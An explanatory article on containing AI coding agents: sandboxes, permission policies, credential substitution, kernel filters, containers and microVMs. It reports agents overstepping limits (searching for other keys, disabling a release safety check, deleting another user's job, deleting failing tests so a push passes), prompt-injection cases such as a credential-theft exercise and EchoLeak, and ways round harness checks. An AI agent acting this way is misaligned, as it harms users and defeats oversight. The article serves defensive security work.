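# Sandboxing and rapid quarantine of AI agents

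## What it means to contain an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts on a computer through tools. It can run commands, open files, call online services and use passwords and access keys. Containing an agent means building the system around it to limit what it can reach, and to let a person or a program cut it off when it exceeds those limits. Many of the ideas come from work around 1970 on shared computers, where the aim was to restrict a user at a terminal.

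### The path of a tool call

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant on their laptop to fix a failing test. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other coding agents follow roughly the same steps.

The model acts on the laptop only through a separate program, the harness. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's request, a list of tools, the current folder, and a short text about which folders the agent may write to. The model responds with text, which is either a reply to the developer, ending the turn, or a request for a tool call. In Codex, the request is a small structured record with the name of a tool (such as the shell), a command, and the folder to run it in. Here the command would probably run the project's tests.

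So far nothing has happened to the laptop. To act on the record, the harness has the operating system start a process, which is a running program with its own private memory. A process cannot open a file or reach the network by itself. It has to make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and runs with full privileges. The kernel either carries out the request or returns an error.

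The tests run, start other processes, and print a result. The harness adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, and the model may then propose an edit and another test run. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

Engineers can place a limit at any point on this path, and each place has its own blind spot.

| Step | A limit that fits there | Its weakness |
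|---|---|---|
| The model generates text | Training, written instructions | Changes only what the model is likely to do |
| The harness receives the call | A short tool list, allow and deny rules, human approval, a second model as reviewer | Covers the command, but not everything the command sets off |
| The kernel answers system calls | Rules on files and network connections | Takes no account of why a program wants a file |
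| Traffic leaves the machine | A firewall, or a proxy that relays only approved connections | An approved destination may still accept stolen data |
| An outside service receives the request | An access key with narrow powers | Protects that one service |
| The output returns to the model | A scan for planted instructions | Can miss them |

The difference between the second and third rows matters most for a coding agent, which writes programs and then runs them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a harness can inspect a tool call before it runs but can't see or control what happens once the call starts a subprocess. An allowed script can therefore still run a command that the harness forbids. Operating system rules cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

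OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates Codex's sandbox mode, which determines what commands can technically do, from its approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default, a local Codex agent has no network access and can write only in the active project folder and temporary folders. Bolin points out that the sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, but not to tools that the user adds through MCP servers (separate programs that offer tools to an agent over a common protocol). Those tools must enforce their own limits.

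### Why an instruction is only a request

The Codex prompt describes the sandbox, but the kernel enforces it, returning the same error for a refused system call whatever the model has generated. Deleting the description would leave the restrictions unchanged, though the agent would run into more errors. If the sandbox were removed and the description kept, only the model's tendency to follow the prompt would keep the agent off the network.

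A model's tendency to resist planted instructions can be strong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that on one benchmark attackers got Claude Opus 4.7 to follow such instructions in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. After 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted, the figure was 5–6%. These rates are low for a model but too high for a security barrier, because an agent makes many calls and an attacker can easily try again.

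In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had entered the prompt, defenses that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the agent's environment can stop such an attack, namely a block on the outgoing connection and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach.

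### Where the trouble comes from

That exercise was an instance of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts their own instructions into the text a model reads. In the more common, indirect form, the instructions are in material the agent fetches while it works. NVIDIA lists code repositories, proposed code changes, project configuration files and replies from MCP servers as carriers. The attack works because the agent loop adds tool output to the same prompt as the developer's request. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as blurring the boundary between data and instructions. Codex labels the items in a prompt by role to show how much weight each should have, but again the model has to apply the weighting. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a specially written email could lead the assistant to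 expose sensitive data without a click from the user.

An agent can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, draws on an internal log of agent misbehavior. In one case a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

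The same log also records agents that understood the task but went beyond what the user had authorized. One hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access keys. Another failed a safety check before a software release and tried again with the check switched off. This kind of overreach is hard to spot because nothing in the reasoning looks hostile. Anthropic listed a model with its own goals as a separate danger, which it had not seen in practice at the time. Overreach alone can lead to a serious breach. SC Media reports that in the summer of 2026, models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped containment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better models may not help. Anthropic observes that they make fewer mistakes but are also better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

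All of these lead to a request to open a file or make a connection, which is the main argument for placing limits in the environment. If an access key never enters the sandbox, no attacker, confused agent or overeager agent can send it anywhere. But containment cannot stop an agent from deleting a failing test to make the test suite pass, because that breaks no file or network rule.

### What has to work for a limit to hold

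A policy is the set of rules on which files, network destinations, tools and credentials an agent may use, and how. For the failing test, the policy might let the agent write in the project folder and run programs, but not use the network or any keys. A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only what the policy allows. It limits what the code inside it can observe, consume and affect but, as AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* stresses, it doesn't show that the code is safe.

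The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. It is usually larger than people expect. On the laptop it includes the processor, the kernel and the program that sets up the sandbox before the agent's command starts. AI Engineer gives the example of runc, a program that launches containers (a kind of sandbox). A 2024 security advisory described set-up flaws in runc that could leave a contained process with access to the host's files. The rules for the running program could not prevent this, because the failure happened before they applied.

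A compromise domain is everything an attacker controls once one component in it is compromised. NVIDIA notes that coding agents run from the command line with the same permissions as the user. Without a sandbox, an attacker who hijacks one command therefore controls the developer's files and keys, and very likely the harness's settings too. An approval rule in those settings gives little protection if the agent can edit the settings file. The component that checks requests has to be outside the compromise domain of whatever it checks.

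### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) turned this into a design principle. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the study's second volume, Anderson calls the working version of this idea "a device to provide containment of programs in execution", which would also describe an agent sandbox today.

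The study set three requirements:

1. The mechanism must always be invoked. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and need the same protection and scrutiny as the mechanism itself.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter proves nothing.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

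Anderson then compared a real system, Honeywell's GCOS III, with these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole did not qualify as the monitor either. Its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and several teams had broken into it, which showed that it was not tamperproof.

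The third requirement is the one that most modern systems fail. Anderson included it because attack exercises can only find flaws. If a team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown.

An agent's harness does badly on all three requirements if it is the only check. Subprocesses escape it, the agent may be able to write to its settings, and it is a large program that changes often. Adding a second model as reviewer, as Claude Code's auto mode does, makes overreach less likely to get through but doesn't meet the third requirement, because nobody can test a language model exhaustively. In Anthropic's own evaluation, the reviewer let through 17% of a small sample of 52 real cases of overreach. When Anthropic made the mode a default in August 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that, in newer results, it still would not have prevented the action in 11% of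 cases. The kernel does much better on the first requirement, since a process normally has to go through it to reach a file or a network. But a present-day kernel is far larger than GCOS III was.

Anderson's 1972 monitor checked a program against the authority of the user on whose behalf it ran. This doesn't carry over directly to a coding agent, which also runs on a user's behalf but may be steered partly by text from strangers. If the agent has the developer's full authority, it will pass every check the developer would, even when hijacked. It needs its own row in the access table, with fewer permissions than the developer has.

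### Kernels, containers, virtual machines and DPUs

If the kernel is too large to verify, one response is to put something else between the agent and whatever matters.

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel limits to a separate file tree, network and list of running programs. The kernel can also cap their memory and processor time. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can undo the separation.

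A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. A layer of software called the hypervisor sits between that kernel and the real hardware. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, or one of the virtual devices that connect the two sides, to reach the host.

A DPU, or data processing unit, is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. It can inspect or block the traffic that passes through it even if an attacker controls the main machine's kernel. How much it can detect inside that machine depends on the access its designers give it. Nvidia's OpenShell and Sentry, announced in September 2026, combine software controls on the main processor with a monitor on a separate chip.

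### Preventing, detecting, quarantining, shutting down

People often use "containment" to mean four different things. Suppose the test run on the laptop contains a planted instruction, and a subprocess tries to send the project's source code to an unknown address.

With prevention, the connection fails, the subprocess gets an error, and the agent can try something else. Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode to work this way. It returns a refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path, so the agent only has to retry if the refusal was wrong. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the model and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

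Detection means that a person or a monitoring program identifies the attempt. A system can prevent attempts without detecting them, so an agent may test the boundary forty times without anyone knowing. If a system detects an attempt but doesn't prevent it, the source code may be gone before anyone reads the alert. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned document steers an agent into sending data by a permitted route, the call is logged as successful and authorized, which leaves little to detect.

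Quarantine cuts a running agent off from the network, its credentials and its tools while keeping its memory, files and logs for examination. It can start only after a problem is detected, so it limits what the agent can do next but cannot retrieve data that has already left.

Shutdown ends one agent's process or stops every agent on a service at once. It is the bluntest of the four because it can destroy evidence held in memory and stop agents that did nothing wrong. It may also leave a copied access key working somewhere else. So in his SC Media commentary, Ziv Karliner, who runs the agent-security vendor Pillar Security, treats revoking credentials and terminating workloads as separate abilities, and he wants companies to verify that they have both before giving an agent more autonomy.

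## Permission limits on files, networks, tools and credentials

A developer's account can usually reach far more than is needed to fix a failing test, including other projects, saved passwords and perhaps the production database. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its job needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), mainly as a way to limit damage, since an accident or attack can do only what the program's permissions allow.

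Their paper also argued for default denial, under which the system refuses every request that no rule permits. Omissions are easier to notice this way than with a list of prohibitions, because a program that lacks a permission it needs gets an error and its user soon complains. If someone leaves out a prohibition, the program gets access it shouldn't have, and probably nobody notices.

AWS puts a gateway between an agent and its remote tools. Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway denies tool calls by default and allows only those the policy permits. AWS says this works at scale only if people find the policy easier to reason about than the agent's behavior.

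Most working systems relax some permission limits. Codex's defaults are strict about writing and network access, but OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that they let commands read almost any file that the user can read. Compilers and build tools depend on files scattered across the machine, so a stricter rule would break many ordinary jobs. However, the looser rule may also let the agent read a configuration file that contains an access key.

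### What a rule contains

A file rule combines a path with a mode, such as reading, writing or deleting. The path is the less reliable part because it can point to one file when the system checks it and another when the program opens it. *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Rex, which checks each file operation against a policy before making the system call. Where possible, Rex then uses a file descriptor, a handle to a file that is already open, so a later change to the path doesn't redirect the operation to another file.

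An agent that can write to a project folder should still be blocked from changing some of the files in it. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, wants to stop agents from writing to their own settings or extensions, even with the user's approval, because those files can contain commands that the harness later runs outside the sandbox. Codex keeps its settings folder and the project's Git folder read-only for the same reason.

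A network rule names a destination and, if possible, the method of the web request, such as GET, which normally fetches data, or POST, which normally sends it. What a rule can restrict depends on where the traffic is checked. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system for confining MCP servers. When a server starts, the system looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites and enters them in a firewall, which drops all other traffic. This adds little overhead, but such a firewall can't check the method. A gateway that relays web requests can, provided that it ends the encrypted connection itself and opens a second one to the destination.

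Approving one destination can also give an agent access to others. GitLab, which runs its own coding agents behind a list of approved domains, points out that an agent that takes over any service on such a list can use that service's connections.

A tool rule names a tool and restricts the arguments (values) that the agent can pass to it. For example, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that allows `send_slack_msg` only when `to` is `alice`. A network rule would treat messages to Alice and to a stranger alike, because both are POST requests to Slack.

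A credential rule states which key the agent may use, and where.

### One policy and four requests

Suppose the project with the failing test depends on a private package registry, which asks for a key, and the developer wants a note in the team's chat when the test passes. A short policy might be:

```
Anything not listed: refuse

Files        read          /project, /usr
             write         /project, except .git and agent settings
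Network      GET           packages.example.com
Tools        run_command   inside the sandbox only
             post_message  only if channel = "#build"
Credentials  registry key  only for packages.example.com
```

Four requests then arrive from the agent.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GET a library from packages.example.com | Allowed | Destination and method match |
| `post_message` to "#build" with the text "Test fixed" | Allowed | Tool and channel match |
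| Read a private key in the developer's home folder | Refused | No rule lists that folder |
| POST an archive of the project to packages.example.com | Refused | The rule for that site permits only GET |

The third request fails because nobody granted access to the folder, even though the policy doesn't mention private keys. The fourth would have succeeded under a rule that named only the destination, and a program could use a registry that accepts uploads to store stolen source code. Restricting the request method blocks the easy way to send data out, but a program can still put data into the address of a GET request.

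Rules for different resources can undercut each other. The chat tool here runs outside the sandbox and makes its own connection. If the developer also let the sandbox send POST requests to the chat service, a script could post to any channel, and the restriction to "#build" would cover only messages the agent sent through the tool.

### Using a key without holding it

Credential substitution lets an agent use a key that never enters its sandbox. Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents that AWS released in October 2026, does this for the keys its user configures, and NVIDIA recommends the approach under the name of secret injection. With the registry key, it would go like this:

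1. The developer gives the real key to a gateway outside the sandbox and names the destination it belongs to.
2. The sandbox starts with a placeholder, a meaningless string, in the setting where programs look for the key.
3. The package manager builds its request as usual, with the placeholder in the key's place.
4. The gateway decrypts the request and checks its destination and method against the policy.
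5. If the request passes, the gateway swaps in the real key and sends the request on over a new encrypted connection. If it doesn't, the gateway refuses it without touching the key.
6. The reply travels back through the gateway to the package manager.

Some services require a signature computed from the key instead of the key itself. The gateway signs calls to AWS, according to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*.

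An agent that prints all its settings will see only placeholders for the configured keys, which are useless to an attacker. With substitution in place, the agent in Anthropic's February exercise would have sent out placeholders instead of cloud credentials.

The agent can still use whatever powers the key has. The gateway adds the key regardless of why a program in the sandbox made the request, so a hijacked agent can use it just as the package manager does. If both the policy and the key allowed deletions at the registry, an agent could delete every package without ever seeing the key. The operator has to limit this at the service by issuing a key with few powers, and can revoke the key there if something goes wrong.

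Substitution also covers only the keys that someone has configured. An agent can still get a real key if it can read a forgotten file that contains one, or if an approved service includes a new key in a reply.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

All the rules so far apply to each request separately. An agent's job may require both reading customer records and making web requests, but a web request made right after reading the records could leak them. To block that sequence while still allowing each action on its own, the enforcement point needs a record of what the agent has already done.

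InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that AWS's older policy language, Cedar, is designed to always give the same answer to the same request, which helps auditors and lets software prove properties of a policy. Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, adds conditions on a log of the agent's tool calls and their outcomes. A condition can depend on whether something happened within a certain period, how many times it happened, how many different values it involved, or what those values add up to. The Dogwood interpreter evaluates each condition against the log and passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the request.

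Strands Box applies Dogwood rules to an agent on a developer's Mac. The macOS kernel confines the agent, whose actions then go through four checkpoints, one each for shell commands, Python code, MCP servers and network traffic. All four use the same policy engine and write to the same history. A rule can therefore block outbound web requests once the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder, whether through a shell command or a Python script.

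In another of AWS's examples, an agent handling an incident may post to Slack at most three times in ten minutes. A fourth post returns an error that names the rule, which signals that the agent should wait. An unexplained error might have led it to look for a workaround, like the agent in Anthropic's log that hit a login error and searched for other keys.

Limits on totals can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. AWS gives the example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three through, because none has completed when the rule checks each one. The rule would refuse the third if it added up requested transfers instead.

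Dogwood policies can include conditions about past events, but the tools that prove properties of Cedar policies don't work on such conditions, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The log has to be trustworthy, because a missing event or a false timestamp produces a wrong decision. A log of tool calls may also contain sensitive data that needs protection.

Strands Box has a gap in this log. A user can use a settings file to give the agent direct access to certain files, and the operating system then enforces the limit. Help Net Security reports that reads and writes to those files bypass the policy engine and are not recorded in its history. If the customer-data folder were among them, the agent could read the records without triggering the rule against outbound requests. For a rule to govern a file, the user must not grant direct access to it, so that the agent can reach it only through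 one of the interpreters.

Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, acknowledges that those interpreters give Strands Box more code to trust than simpler sandboxes have, and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

### Who sets the limits

Most commonly, the harness asks the user before each risky action. NVIDIA's red team warns that users who face a stream of requests start to approve them without reading. Yet the team also considers it inadequate to approve a kind of exception once and let the agent repeat it, which means more requests. Its solution is to make exceptions rare. Under this approach, a company forbids access to certain critical files, and no user can override that. The agent can work freely in the project folder, except on the settings stored there, and has a few specific extra permissions, such as reading one named key. The user decides case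 by case on anything else.

The alternative is to fix the limits before the agent starts. Hazmat, an open-source tool that runs coding agents under a separate user account, can print before a session which folder the agent may write to, which paths it may only read, and whether it has network access. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* describes a demonstration in which a contained command writes a file to the project but fails to read a private key from the user's home folder.

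A user may not know what a tool needs, so AgentBound has the tool's developer list it, much as Android does with phone apps. Each MCP server comes with a manifest of general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. The user then limits each capability to a particular folder or address. If the agent asks for anything outside the manifest, AgentBound stops the server.

Bühler and colleagues had language models draft manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the drafts to the developers. Developers who replied judged 80.9% of the drafts correct as they stood. About one in five needed a correction, so the drafts are useful starting points but need review before installation. In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the attacks and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

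A manifest is written for a tool, but the right permissions often depend on the task. Progent has a language model write a new policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The agent finds that it must summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model proposes allowing messages to that account only. One of the recent emails, however, contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

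That instruction may also mislead the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether each proposed change would allow anything the old policy didn't. If not, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. At worst, the planted instruction can produce a request for permission to send email, which an attentive user will turn down.

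Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which should make people less likely to approve requests out of habit. An operator can also set Progent to approve every expansion of permissions automatically, but that would remove the guarantee.

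The benefit of such a defense depends on the model. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without any defense, both resisted the one attack it used in all 20 trials. Weaker models still need protection. In the banking tests of *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written company policies into checks on tool calls, attacks on undefended Gemma and Llama models succeeded 46.5% and 44.1% of the time.

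AWS offers companies model-drafted policies through its Greenlight service, described in Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). A model writes rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks the rules for conflicts and for routes to resources outside the approved set. Before accepting a change, a team can see which of its recorded calls the new rule would have blocked. This is probably easier to judge than the text of the rule.

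### A contract in the kernel

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes advance authorization furthest. A person declares a set of files and folders and chooses one of three settings for each. "Allow" adds no restriction, "deny" blocks access, and "no egress" lets a program use the file locally but then blocks that program from the network. A model may suggest settings, but they have no effect until the person has confirmed every one.

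The launcher then creates the task's first process and pauses it. A privileged service loads the contract into the Linux kernel, attaches it to that process and reads it back to check it. The process stays paused unless all of these steps succeed, so the agent never runs without its limits.

ContractWarden's enforcement relies on eBPF, which loads small programs into the kernel after an automatic safety check. ContractWarden attaches these programs to the points where the kernel permits or denies a file or network operation. More familiar kernel filters such as Landlock and seccomp also restrict resources, but they don't by themselves follow data from one program to the next.

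Suppose the customer records have the "no egress" setting. When a program opens them, the kernel marks the program. If the program writes a copy, the kernel marks the copy, and any program that reads the copy gets the mark too. The mark also passes to child processes and through pipes and local sockets, which programs use to exchange data on one machine. A marked program can't open a network connection or send anything over an existing one, so an agent can't get around the restriction by connecting before it reads the records.

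This is the same rule as in the customer-data example in Strands Box, but here the kernel detects every attempt to open the file, and the gap for directly granted files doesn't arise. The rule is also much blunter, because ContractWarden has no list of approved destinations and a marked program loses all network access. A harness that ran inside the task and read the records would lose its connection to a remote model. The task can't remove the mark, and the prototype has no trusted way to remove it for the task.

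Cui and colleagues wrote 19 security tests and ran each 30 times, and all 570 runs passed. The tests included renamed and linked files, connections opened in advance, recycled process numbers and failures during set-up. On workloads that mostly opened and read files, ContractWarden added about 12–13% to the running time in a virtual machine and 36–62% on a physical one. ActPlane, the most similar earlier system, added 33–61% in the virtual machine and 137–179% on the physical one.

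The 570 runs repeat 19 cases, which the designers derived from their own threat model. They are good evidence that the mechanism behaves consistently on the paths it covers. It doesn't cover undeclared files, some kinds of devices and channels between programs, or a kernel that an attacker already controls. The team has not yet measured it on realistic agent workloads.

How well people would use such a contract is also untested. Cui and colleagues say user studies are needed to show whether people choose the right settings, how long they need, and whether they tire of the task. A contract could plausibly work better than a stream of approvals because a person makes the choices once, without an agent waiting, but people who approve requests without reading them might treat a contract the same way.

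### When every step is permitted

One of Brooker's examples of a rule that depends on history lets an agent run `git push`, which uploads its code changes, only after the tests have passed. An agent can meet that condition by deleting the failing test, because the remaining tests pass. It can then push broken code to the rest of the team without having any action refused.

In a more dangerous example from OpenAI, an agent with write access to the project could alter a code-formatting tool installed there. If the user's editor runs that tool each time a file is saved, the altered code runs outside the sandbox with the user's permissions. Git often ignores the folder that holds such tools, so the change might not show up in a list of modified files. OpenAI relies on the model's training to prevent harmful actions that the sandbox allows.

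*NOMOS* measured some of this harm. With its rules in place, AgentDojo recorded no successful attacks on the banking tasks for either model. But the agent still followed planted instructions to divert payments to payees the user already knew, which the benchmark's score doesn't count. In nine cases with the Llama model on office tasks, the agent carried out deletions ordered by an attacker. In one travel task, it emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request, which the written policy didn't forbid.

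Tighter rules soon block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* restricted payments to a list of known payees, which blocked seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. The same restriction would have allowed the diverted payments in *NOMOS*, which went to known payees. A spending cap, such as the $100 a day that Brooker suggests for a payments service, would limit the loss but would not identify which payment was wrong.

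Bühler and colleagues accept that access control can't prevent an attack that stays within the policy. Real incidents often stay within it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, found that in most of the cases it collected, the agent had used network access that someone had granted for the job or left open by mistake, and hadn't escaped from a sandbox. In one case, a consumer agent using a gym's booking service cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked. The service didn't check whose booking it was. A rule that let the agent cancel bookings would have let it cancel that one too, unless the rule listed the user's own booking numbers.

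## Isolation boundaries from process to virtual machine

Even a well-written policy needs a mechanism to enforce it while the test run executes unreviewed code on the laptop. These mechanisms differ mainly in how much privileged code the test run can attack, which ranges from the machine's entire shared kernel to the smaller layer beneath a virtual machine.

Stronger separation usually means slower start-up, higher memory use or reduced compatibility, and the makers of coding agents have mostly chosen weaker separation than the strongest available. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build as lacking a separate kernel. In Prasakis's informal survey, which included 68 users of coding agents, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. He recruited respondents largely through his own contacts and a university course, so the figure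 is only a rough indication.

The weakest boundary is the ordinary process. The processor stops one process from reading another's memory, and *Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs each agent as a separate process partly for this reason. But processes share the file system by default, so an agent that can't read a password from the browser's memory may well be able to open the file where the browser stores it.

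### Kernel filters

Linux offers every process many system calls, most of which a given program never uses. Seccomp lets a process attach a small filter program that the kernel runs on each call. The filter can allow the call, log it, return an error, kill the process, or pass the decision to another process. Child processes inherit the filter.

A seccomp filter can check a system call's number and arguments, but not the memory those arguments point to. When a program opens a file, it passes the address of the file's name, and the filter can't read the name at that address. This restriction is deliberate, because a program could otherwise pass a harmless name and replace it after the filter's check but before the kernel acted. As a result, seccomp can forbid a whole type of operation but can't distinguish the project folder from the developer's home folder. The Linux kernel documentation's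 *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox".

Landlock lets a process restrict its own access without administrator rights. The process gives the kernel a list of folders and network ports, with the operations to keep for each, and then restricts itself to that list. It can later add restrictions but never remove them, and its child processes inherit them (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*).

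Landlock's network rules cover TCP and UDP ports, not addresses. Nearly all encrypted web traffic uses port 443, so a rule that opens this port for the package registry also opens it for every other website. For files, the kernel checks read permission when a program opens the file, not at each later read, so the harness has to apply the rules before the process has any sensitive files open.

Older kernels support fewer kinds of rule. Salaün advises programs to apply whatever rules the kernel supports, so they still run but with less protection than their developers intended. Sandlock, a sandbox built from Landlock and seccomp, instead refuses to start on kernels older than Linux 6.12.

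On macOS, Seatbelt does a similar job. The kernel checks a process's operations against a profile that lists what it may do. Open-source agent sandboxes such as Agent Safehouse depend on Seatbelt. Prasakis does not settle how Seatbelt compares with a virtual machine. An agent running under Seatbelt still makes requests to the host's kernel, though the kernel may refuse most of them based on the profile.

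Filters add little overhead. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) timed a command that only prints text. It took about 6 milliseconds in their Sandlock sandbox, of which the sandbox added about 5, and about 44 times as long in a Docker container. The Redis database ran as fast in Sandlock as without it, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker.

Rules that name a particular host are slower to enforce, because a supervisor outside the sandbox has to handle each message. The round trip for a small message between two programs on the same machine rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The added delay is negligible next to the 0.1 to 10 seconds an agent waits for a model's reply.

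Wang works for the company behind Sandlock. The tests ran on a single workstation, and Sandlock passed all ten checks of whether it blocked what it should, but these were simple cases, such as a read outside the permitted folders. Wang and Zheng assume the kernel is sound, and they recommend a microVM when mutually hostile users share a machine.

### Containers

A container relies on two other kernel features. Namespaces give it its own file tree, process list and network. If the developer's private key isn't in that file tree, an attempt to open it from inside the container fails because the file doesn't exist there. Control groups, or cgroups, cap the container's memory and processor time and can also limit its number of processes. With these limits, a program that endlessly copies itself uses up the container's allowance rather than the whole laptop's resources.

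Salaün points out that namespaces were not designed for access control. They lack fine-grained rules, and their complexity can cause security problems. Container software usually adds a seccomp filter for this reason.

Container isolation depends on correct configuration as well as on the host's kernel and the program that launches the container. Frontier models have escaped misconfigured containers in tests, and *Airlock* (2026) cites a paper on measuring that ability.

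### gVisor and WebAssembly

Google's gVisor keeps the container but puts a substitute kernel between it and the host's kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes gVisor's two parts. The Sentry imitates a Linux kernel and handles most of the container's system calls itself, while the Gofer passes file requests to the host. The Sentry usually runs as an ordinary program, so an attacker who takes it over gets only that program's limited permissions and still has to break the host's kernel.

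The Sentry needs the host's kernel for some of its work, so the separation is weaker than in a full virtual machine. It also lacks some system calls, so it supports fewer programs than Docker, as *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents deployed in healthcare, puts the added delay at roughly 2–5 milliseconds per new TCP connection and the overhead on sequential file reads at roughly 20–40%. Users barely noticed the slowdown because those agents spent 500–3,000 milliseconds waiting for each model response. A coding agent that compiles a large project makes far more file requests, so the overhead would probably slow it noticeably.

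WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that a program called a runtime executes inside its own process. Code in this format can use only the memory the runtime assigns to it and call only the functions the runtime provides. It never calls the kernel directly, so if the runtime provides no function for opening files, the code cannot open them.

The runtime, however, has to be correct, because it runs with the permissions of its host process and a memory error in it could give an attacker those permissions. Compatibility is a larger problem. A shell, Git and a package manager all need an operating system, and somebody has to adapt each one before it can run this way. WebAssembly therefore suits a single tool or a short calculation better than a whole coding session.

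### A file read and a connection, with one kernel and with two

A microVM is a virtual machine that includes little more than a single workload needs. Firecracker, which AWS uses for its Lambda and Fargate services, emulates only a few devices, so there is less code for an attacker to target.

Suppose the test run reads a settings file in the project and then connects to packages.example.com. In the microVM, the project is on a virtual disk, which is one large file on the host.

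| Step | In a container | In a microVM |
|---|---|---|
| The test asks to open the file | The host's kernel receives the request | The microVM's kernel receives it |
| A kernel looks up the path | The host's kernel searches its own file system | The microVM's kernel searches the virtual disk |
| The data arrives | The host's kernel copies it to the test | Firecracker fetches numbered blocks through the host's kernel, and the microVM's kernel assembles the file |
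| The test opens a connection | The host's kernel sets it up and builds the packets | The microVM's kernel does this and gives the packets to a virtual network card |
| The packets leave | The host's kernel applies the firewall rules and sends them | Firecracker gives them to the host's kernel, which applies the firewall rules and sends them |

In the container, the host's kernel handles every system call the test makes. The kernel's file and network code is long and runs with full privileges. If a malicious test triggers a serious flaw in that code, the attacker may gain control of the kernel, and with it the developer's files and every other container on the machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a kernel bug in one container as a bug in all of them. Adding more kernel filters doesn't remove the danger, because the compromised kernel also enforces seccomp, Landlock, namespaces and cgroups.

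The same flaw in the microVM's kernel gives the attacker control of only one task's virtual machine. To reach the host, they need a second flaw in a virtual device, the hypervisor or the processor. On Linux, the usual hypervisor, KVM, is part of the host's kernel, so a microVM greatly reduces the amount of host kernel code exposed to the attacker but doesn't eliminate it. Some specialists consider even this isolation too weak. *Airlock* cites an August 2026 post from the security firm Trail of Bits titled "VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents".

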